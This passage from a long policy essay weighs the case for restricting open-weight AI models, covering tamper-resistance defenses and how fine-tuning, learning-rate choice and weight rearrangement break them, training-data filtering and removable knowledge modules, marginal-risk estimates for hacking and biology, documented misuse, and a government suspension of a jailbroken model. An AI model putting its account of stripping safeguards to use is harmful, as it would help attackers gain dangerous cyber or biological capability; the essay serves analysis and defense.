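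Some defenses did better against a deliberately weakened attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. After the team tuned its settings for that attack, a defense called Booster cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. The weakened attack roughly matches the situation of a business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, a few of which are harmful. Rosati and colleagues separate such accidental misuse, where slowing harmful training is worthwhile, from attacks by motivated people. Step 2 is about motivated people, and against the full-strength version of the same attack, even the tuned defenses left harmfulness scores of 0.82 or more.

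These results fit a wider pattern that Casper and colleagues describe. Researchers who propose a defense often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test these defenses, the best last several hundred steps, and leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens. The defenses that last longer tend to seriously damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

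Rosati and colleagues showed how such a gap can arise. They fine-tuned a TAR-defended model to see how quickly it would recover the answers to a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which guessing scores 25%. An attacker chooses the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. At the lowest rate they tried, the model's score rose from 29% to 31% after 510 steps, so a team that tested only that rate would have reported that the defense worked. At a rate ten times higher, the score reached 64% after about 66 steps.

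The number of training steps needed to break a safeguard may not be the right measure of its tamper resistance, since Kuo and colleagues found that TAR and SEAM also fail against simple methods that need no training.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Most of these defenses leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to block access to it. "Unlearning" methods try to delete the knowledge after training but tend to hide it instead. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

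A developer can instead keep the knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first checked every document against a list of key terms drawn from about 24,000 scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the data, passed. A small model trained on almost 200,000 labeled documents then judged the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second check and removed every document flagged in the first.

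The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defenses. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles, which quickly disabled one of those earlier defenses, did not give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

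The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But their filter discarded many harmless documents, and their tests of ordinary ability covered biology only up to college level. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove, so a research virologist might notice gaps that the tests could not reveal. The test of dangerous knowledge is also limited because it uses harmless stand-in questions about facts, and someone who can answer them may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

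A user can also supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it answered questions about the passage well. Adding one of the earlier defenses prevented this, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text at once.

How much this matters is disputed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds less. But experts find and combine sources better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If it is true, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would be a worse research assistant, even with a search engine.

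Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the experiments so far that removing a whole scientific field from the training data can give a model durable protection, while removing examples of a simple tendency, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, does not. Filtering out narrow topics within a science has also worked poorly. Filtering had little effect when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss, so the details of the method evidently matter. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attacking a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

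### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filtered model also lacks the removed knowledge when a vaccine researcher needs it. To serve that researcher, a developer has to train a second model on the full data, and a third for security specialists, which is too expensive for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), meant to get the same result from one training run. The work was a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic.

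A model of this type processes text through a series of layers. GRAM adds a few small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject, beside the large core that handles everything else. The output of the enlarged part of a layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the list of numbers that enters it and h_out the list that leaves. E₁ is the calculation that the core performs, and E₂ to E_N are those of the modules. Each *m* is a switch with the value 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always on.

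When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the virology module is on and its weights always change. The core's weights change only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most virology-specific knowledge collects in the module. On ordinary text, the core learns while the modules are mostly off, so it learns to work well without them. Before release, the developer can set the virology switch to 0 or remove the module.

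Roland and colleagues compare each version with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the version predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a trial on children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep and 0.94 on general material, while separately filtered models scored 0.96 on both. On one typical deleted topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. Both scores on the deleted topic are well above zero because general language skill helps with every topic.

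The researchers then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language that stood in for specialist code. GRAM again came close to matching filtering, with a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered versions. When only half the data had labels, GRAM was better than filtering at keeping the unwanted subjects out, scoring 0.60 against 0.85 (lower is better). This matters because no developer can label everything correctly. In further experiments with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on deleted subjects fell further behind the ordinary model's as the models grew, while performance on the kept subjects stayed close to it.

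Roland and colleagues tested only a small attack, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a larger effort to bring back part of the knowledge. They also caution that closely entangled subjects may be impossible to separate, and that they don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would blur the boundaries. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) has some evidence on the last point. Its variant puts hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", blocks that a model already uses for different kinds of text. Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards did not spread that knowledge to the rest of the model, and the developer could then remove the experts from the public version.

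Anthropic describes the GRAM results as preliminary, says it has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure that it ever will. But it cited the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer in a July 2026 statement denying that it wanted to ban them. Anthropic sells closed models and is a partner in the research, so it has a stake in the question. Still, the method could appeal to other developers commercially, because they could publish the reduced model and sell access to the full one, which keeps the valuable abilities.

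### Limits in principle

Some of the failures may have a common mathematical cause. Rosati and colleagues treat tamper-resistant training as an attempt to slow an attacker's training down, and ask what determines its speed. For one of the fastest standard methods, under simplifying assumptions, the number of steps needed is about

k = √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

Here *d* is the distance between the released weights and weights that would serve the attacker, and ε is how close the attacker wants to get to the best achievable loss. L measures how sharply the loss surface curves as the weights change. On a sharply curved surface, training has to take short steps to avoid overshooting, so it needs more of them.

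*d* is usually small because pre-training has already brought the weights close to what most tasks require, so the defender has to increase the curvature, *L*, instead. Rosati and colleagues found a way to make *L* much larger by rewriting some of the weights without changing the model's outputs. Applying it to ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds. Doubling the number of steps an attacker needs requires about four times the curvature, but the defender can raise the curvature as far as they like.

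Unfortunately, the same researchers prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of such defenses, including their own, using compute that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The compute needed to train a model grows faster, because developers also give larger models more data. The gap between the compute needed to build a model and the compute needed to break this kind of defense would therefore widen as models grow. The researchers conclude that future defenses will have to do something other than slow training down.

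Some of the same researchers have since questioned another candidate, keeping harmful knowledge out of the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's ignorance at release does not guarantee that it will learn slowly afterward. If a developer excludes a set of harmful documents completely, the finished weights contain no information about them. But the model may still have learned related things from harmless text, and the arrangement of its weights may still make new learning fast. The paper gives a simple example that contains no information about the forbidden answers but recovers them in a single training step.

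They also retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. After a short attack, the unfiltered model scored 60% on questions held back from the attack, and the filtered model scored 45%. The researchers then used little compute to rewrite the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, and the same attack brought it to 54%. On the questions used in the attack, the difference between the two models disappeared. A similar change to the unfiltered model slowed its learning so much that it scored slightly below the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once this effect is taken into account.

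That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. Each result rests on three runs, and on the held-back questions the gap shrank from 15 points to 6 without closing. The attack was also different from the much longer one that the filtered models withstood in 2025. But the retest does show that part of the advantage came from how the weights were arranged, which an attacker can change. The finding that filtered models lack the knowledge when they are released still stands, but it is now uncertain how long that lasts once someone tries to teach them.

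Neither proof establishes step 2. One covers only defenses that work by slowing training down. The other shows that removing information is not a guarantee by itself. According to the paper that presents it, a guarantee would also need some constraint on how an attack proceeds after release. Work on mathematically verifiable limits for AI models has begun, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has demonstrated such limits on a frontier model.

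### How much cost would be enough

Even the strongest published result involved a cheap attack. The long attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that comes to roughly $100, so the experiment shows only that $100 worth of computing was not enough. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether the need for training data would hold attackers back.

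Larger models might be better protected. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. If resistance grew in proportion to the cost of training, a model that cost $20 million to train would withstand an attack costing about $11,000. Nobody has tested this, and the evidence is mixed. Roland and colleagues found that an attack of fixed size recovered less as models grew. But larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which would help an attacker who chooses examples well.

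Whether $11,000 would be enough depends on what the defense protects. It would not be enough to protect refusals in general, because a single person who pays it can post the stripped model for everyone. Most of the thousand or more people and groups who publish stripped models would stop if each attempt cost $11,000, but a company selling uncensored chatbots, a criminal group or a hostile state would not. To protect refusals, a defense must cost more to remove than the most willing publisher would pay, and no existing defense comes near that.

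A safeguard that keeps knowledge of one dangerous field out of a model could be easier to undo and still be enough. Many people want a chatbot that never refuses, but few want one that has learned to make pathogens. The attacker would also have to collect accurate text on the subject and check what the model had learned from it, which takes much of the expertise that a novice wanted from the model. A novice could still wait for an expert to restore the knowledge and post the result, but fewer people would do this than remove a chatbot's refusals, because they would be helping strangers commit mass murder. A defense that took $11,000 and a few months of skilled work to undo might therefore keep the knowledge from most lone individuals, though it would hardly slow a government laboratory.

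A strong defense protects only the models that have it. If restoring the dangerous knowledge to one open-weight model cost $1 million, but an equally capable model from another developer had only refusals, which anyone could remove for $200, an attacker would use the second model. To break the argument at step 2, a defense must be expensive to undo, yet cheap and harmless enough that every developer of a comparably capable open-weight model will use it. Filtering comes closest, since it adds less than 1% to the cost of training and had no measured effect on unrelated abilities, but it has not yet withstood a long attack by outsiders who know how to rearrange the weights first.

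## Step 3: how much danger a stripped model adds

A stripped model will help with a crime if someone asks, but step 3 holds only if many people can use it to do grave harm that they could not do otherwise. Open-weight image generators have plainly made it easier to create fake sexual pictures of real people. The best open-weight language models now add some danger for poorly defended computer networks. In biology, the largest laboratory trial found that models gave novices little benefit, but the participants used models from mid-2025, and anyone can now download stronger ones.

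### Marginal risk

This step requires comparing the danger with the model to the danger without it, which researchers often fail to do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse open models, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, but the model adds little danger if the same information is on Wikipedia.

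Under their framework, an analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then establishes how much harm those attackers can already do with existing tools, and how well existing defenses stop them. The analyst can estimate the marginal risk, the harm that the model adds, only after these steps. The analyst also considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the estimate.

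In its simplest form, the calculation is

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − d) × H

N is the number of people who attempt the attack in a year. Of these, a share p₁ would manage to launch it with the stripped model, and a share p₀ with the best tool they could otherwise get. Defenses stop a share d of the attacks launched, and H is the average harm from an attack that gets through.

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a scam each year and another 1,000 attempt a poisoning. With the same stripped model, 10% of each group would succeed if no filter stopped them. Manuals, search engines and older models would already get 9% of the scammers that far, and mail filters catch 80% of the scams, so the model adds 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 2 successful scams a year. Existing tools would get only 0.1% of the poisoners that far, and no filter protects their victims, so the model adds 1,000 × 0.099,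 or 99 poisonings a year, each far worse than a scam. A test of the model alone would give the same score, 10%, in both cases. The formula assumes that the same people try with or without the model, but an easy tool might tempt others to try.

Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software security flaws, because attackers had automated that search for years and defenders could run the same tools on their own code. For fake sexual images, they thought the marginal risk was considerable and plausible defenses would be hard to mount. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person, and others can then use it on a laptop or phone without any skill.

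### A model trained to be dangerous

OpenAI made a similar comparison in its safety tests before publishing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained away nearly all of the model's refusals. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer questions from expert collections, and for hacking they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

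The modified model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one internal biology test and scored lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the modified model roughly equaled o3 and beat DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival, by 3 to 5 points on average. The hacking training barely helped, and without hints neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks.

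These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group found the modified model did not reach "High". OpenAI was judging its own product, but the comparison, if anything, overstated the danger of gpt-oss relative to its rivals, since they did not get the same dangerous training.

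Wallace and colleagues also pointed out a weakness in the method. If every developer compares a new model only with the latest open-weight rivals, small increases in danger can add up to a dangerous level without any single release looking alarming. In the poisoning example, if ten releases each raised the success rate by one percentage point, every developer could truthfully report a small addition, but together they would have raised the rate from almost nothing to 10%.

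The baseline has since moved in this way. Meta compared its programming model CWM with other open models, including gpt-oss. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that publishing CWM is unlikely to add catastrophic biological or chemical risk, because it performs at or below the level of those models. This comparison is reasonable for a developer deciding on a single release, but a government deciding whether to restrict open weights in general has to compare a world with all these models to a world with none.

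### Cyberattacks

The 2025 hacking results are out of date. By mid-2026, open-weight models could get through much of a simulated attack. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months in 2025.

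The testers gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require ten years of experience. For each open-weight model, the testers found closed models with a similar success rate and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched two closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

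The upper figure, seven months, comes from a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The American government's testing center, CAISI (2026), rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. Opus 4.6 is one of the two February models in AISI's comparison.

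Later releases have gone further. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had managed that before, and the two best succeeded six and seven times out of ten. K3 was much weaker at writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The security company Irregular likewise found K3 clearly more capable than GLM-5.2 but still unable to solve anything in the company's hardest set of tests, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In August Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's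 new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

UK AISI / CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They tested it on a simulated network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not carry over to a well-guarded bank. Skilled criminals could already break into weak networks, so the added risk comes from people who could not, and from targets that were never worth a skilled person's time. Price matters as much as ability. AISI estimates that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

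The 2024 finding of low marginal risk is therefore no longer enough to show that a stripped model adds little danger. It covered only the search for software flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues warned at the time against treating different cyber threats as one. A model that can carry out an attack from break-in to theft replaces much more of the attacker's skill than one that points out a bug.

### Biology

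AI can bring novices up to the level of experts on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

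About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That lowers the marginal risk of a stripped model, because a closed model that answers anyway is a good substitute. If operators improved their filters, closed models would no longer be a good substitute, and open-weight models would become relatively more dangerous.

The results in a real laboratory were very different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without teachers on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet. The others also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.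 Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The group with AI did get further. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members learned to grow cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might not have helped at all, or it might have more than doubled the chance of success, but it almost certainly did not multiply that chance by five.

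*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, found that one cause of the result was participants' choice of materials and method, which a model can work out on a screen. Some people had taken the result as proof that a text-based assistant cannot replace practice at the bench. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a list and a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but according to their notebooks, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

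If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then succeeded at the same rate as those who chose correctly, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

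Models now also do more of the technical work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that AI agents matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on tasks that called for creativity. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which measure, among other things, how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own.

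Participants in the laboratory trial used closed models that open-weight models have since overtaken in general ability. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after the trial ended. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models on biology and refused none of the sensitive tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The reassuring 2025 tests of gpt-oss are therefore a poor guide to the best open-weight models of late 2026. A stripped model today probably gives a novice more help than the trial participants got, but higher test scores don't show how much more. The trial also studied only novices, so it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same model.

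### Documented misuse

In the clearest cases of harm from open-weight models, people have used them to make sexual images of real victims. Kapoor and colleagues cite several such incidents. The link to open weights is fairly easy to establish because people share generators tailored for the purpose, and outsiders can examine the tool as well as the pictures. These images seriously harm the people depicted, but this is not the kind of catastrophe that could justify steps 4 to 6.

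It is much harder to establish which model an attacker used in a cyberattack. The operator of a closed model can search its own records, while researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, used logs from the attackers' own computers. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes the requests in those logs, which the attackers typed into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These tools normally send the work to models in the cloud. The attackers found closed models useful, so a stripped model would have added less for them than for someone the operators had blocked.

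Nobody keeps central records of how an open-weight model is used when it runs on an attacker's own machine. Investigators learn of such use only if they obtain the machine or the attacker leaves a model file or a prompt behind. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether those tools relied on open models.

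Attackers can also hide behind other people's systems. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Tracing the computing bill would then lead investigators to the victim instead of the attacker. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organizations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. This shows how far AI extends one person's reach, but the attack's size doesn't show whether it depended on open weights. To show that it did, investigators would have to establish which models ran the agents and that a closed model would not have worked.

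Published cases therefore probably understate the use of open-weight models, by an unknown amount. A short list of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and no evidence that they are common.

### What a few months are worth

AISI says defenders can use the months between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one to prepare. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. If the lag of four to seven months held for them, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November. AISI cautions that it cannot predict from its estimate whether open-weight developers will repeat jumps of that size.

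A short lag can mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, task length grows by a factor of 1.8 in four months (2^(4/4.7)) and 2.8 in seven. So the best closed models could handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open-weight models can. The April models exceeded this trend, which widens the difference until open-weight models make a similar gain.

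The safety gained from the delay depends on how fast defenders act. Suppose the delay is five months. A defender finds a flaw with a new closed model in the first month, and the software's maker publishes a fix in the second. A company that installs the fix within another month is safe two months before attackers can download an equivalent model. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year might not install it until the fourteenth month, and would be exposed for nine months.

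Research takes time too. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results about six months later, in February 2026. AISI estimates that open models generally lag closed ones by four to eight months, so an open equivalent may already be public by the time a careful trial has shown that a closed model is dangerous. METR (2026), which tests AI models, notes that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles.

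### Attackers and defenders

A dangerous ability can still leave society safer if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July from technology companies and investors, concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released. But it argues that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparable models, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed within days, saying in an Anthropic statement that broad access was at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defense would take years even in the best case. Both sides have money at stake, but the letter's argument is stronger for cybersecurity and Amodei's for biology.

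The signatories have a stronger case on software. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owner, and one fix protects every computer that installs it. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Open weights suit organizations that cannot send confidential code to an outside company, or that must check a lot of code on a small budget.

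But defenders can get comparable capabilities without open weights. They can pay for closed models that are several months ahead, unless the operators' safeguards interfere with legitimate security work. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the risk was low because they assumed defenders would keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them. Defenders have better tools because the strongest models are closed and open models lag behind them. If developers published the weights of their strongest models immediately, attackers and defenders would get them at the same time.

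Events in October 2026 tested the other half of the assumption, that defenders will do the work. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reconsidered earlier views after a burst of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert thinks the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialize, but takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, with more people making repairs. Because disclosed flaws can be fixed, wide access probably helps organizations that update quickly at least as much as it helps attackers, but it probably harms those that update slowly.

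Disease is different because nobody can send a fix to every human body. A vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and injected. A better model speeds up mainly the design, and far fewer people design vaccines than maintain software. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines, which was exceptionally fast but still took far longer than the lag between closed and open models. Some protections, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, can be in place before an outbreak, but they do not depend on giving everyone a model either. The signatories' argument about comparable capabilities therefore does not apply to biology.

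The other half of Amodei's argument, that an attack might be quick, is a forecast. He presents it as a worry about sufficiently capable models and wants models tested before release to find out whether it is right. In the 2025 trial, about 95% of the novices with AI failed to finish a safe imitation of part of the work during eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. If the forecast is right, disease is the field where the strongest form of step 3 is true. Otherwise, slow defense matters less, because few people could start an outbreak.

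### Evidence that would settle the step

The lag between closed models and their open-weight equivalents offers a natural experiment for cyberattacks. If successful attacks by unskilled people rise soon after a new ability appears in closed models, and do not rise again when an open-weight equivalent arrives, then open weights add little danger. A second rise would suggest that they add more. Detecting either pattern would require incident responders to record every model file and prompt they recover, and to count attacks consistently. Laboratories could also run trials in which unskilled people attack actively defended networks, some using a stripped model and others using the free tools that existed before it.

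For biology, somebody would have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and far more people. If 6.6% of the internet group completed the work, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual level of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues had about 77 per group. Detecting a fivefold effect would take roughly 32. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect.

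To measure marginal risk, such a trial would also need three groups: one with only the internet, one with a closed model and its normal safeguards, and one with a stripped open-weight model. If the last two groups did equally well, restricting the release of weights would prevent little harm, because people could do as much with a closed model. If the group with the stripped model did much better than the group with the closed model, the difference would measure the danger that open weights add.

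## Step 4: how governments have responded when safeguards failed

Step 4 is the claim that governments must restrict the release of model weights once they accept that anyone can remove a dangerous model's safeguards. In June 2026, the American government forced a closed model off the market for 18 days over a jailbreak. In August, it left open-weight models out of its new safety reviews, even though one such model, Kimi K3, had just proved both capable and poorly guarded. Fragile safeguards have so far not led it to restrict open weights, and the European Union has only placed duties on the developers of the largest models.

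### The record before 2026

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the risks of open-weight AI models. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks without restricting publication. The NTIA knew that users could remove a model's safeguards, but did not think this alone was enough to justify restrictions. It also considered how much danger open models added beyond that of existing tools.

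California came closer to a restriction. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that such a model did not help anyone cause mass casualties or similar harm. This duty covered most versions modified by other people, so a company that published weights would have been responsible for copies whose safeguards had been removed. Critics thought companies would stop publishing weights rather than take that risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it targeted only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

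The EU's AI Act also sets a threshold for training compute, at 10²⁵ calculations. Below it, a developer who publishes a model under an open-source license is exempt from some of the paperwork required of closed developers, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above it, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the exemption ends. Open and closed developers must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

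Europe has taken a mild form of step 4, since a duty to test before release is a release restriction in the broad sense. But the duty applies to both open and closed models above a training compute threshold, regardless of how easily their refusals can be removed. The Commission's power over market access is also weaker against open weights, because copies stay in circulation. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, judged existing rules unprepared for this problem.

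In the United States, by contrast, the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control in January 2025 but deliberately left out published weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It released its own AI policy plan in July. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of that plan in a database of AI policy documents, lists support for open-source AI among the plan's aims.

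### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Mythos 5, which the company says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. Fable 5, the public version, uses the same model with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic, government testers and outside firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

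Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from both versions, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions for everyone that night. An American official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

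Commerce did not publish the letter, so lawyers had to infer its legal basis. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* both point to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce's regulations under the act treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without public notice or comment. It had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls to cut off access to an AI model before.

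The law fits this use imperfectly. Weights are clearly a technology that a company could export, but Fable's customers never receive them, so an order limited to the weights would have left customers alone and locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including people who might have fixed the flaw. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could arguably treat some answers as controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use hacking tools. Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is far less clear. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have had to argue that Anthropic's filters could not hold back the dangerous answers, so the order's legality depended partly on how good the safeguards were.

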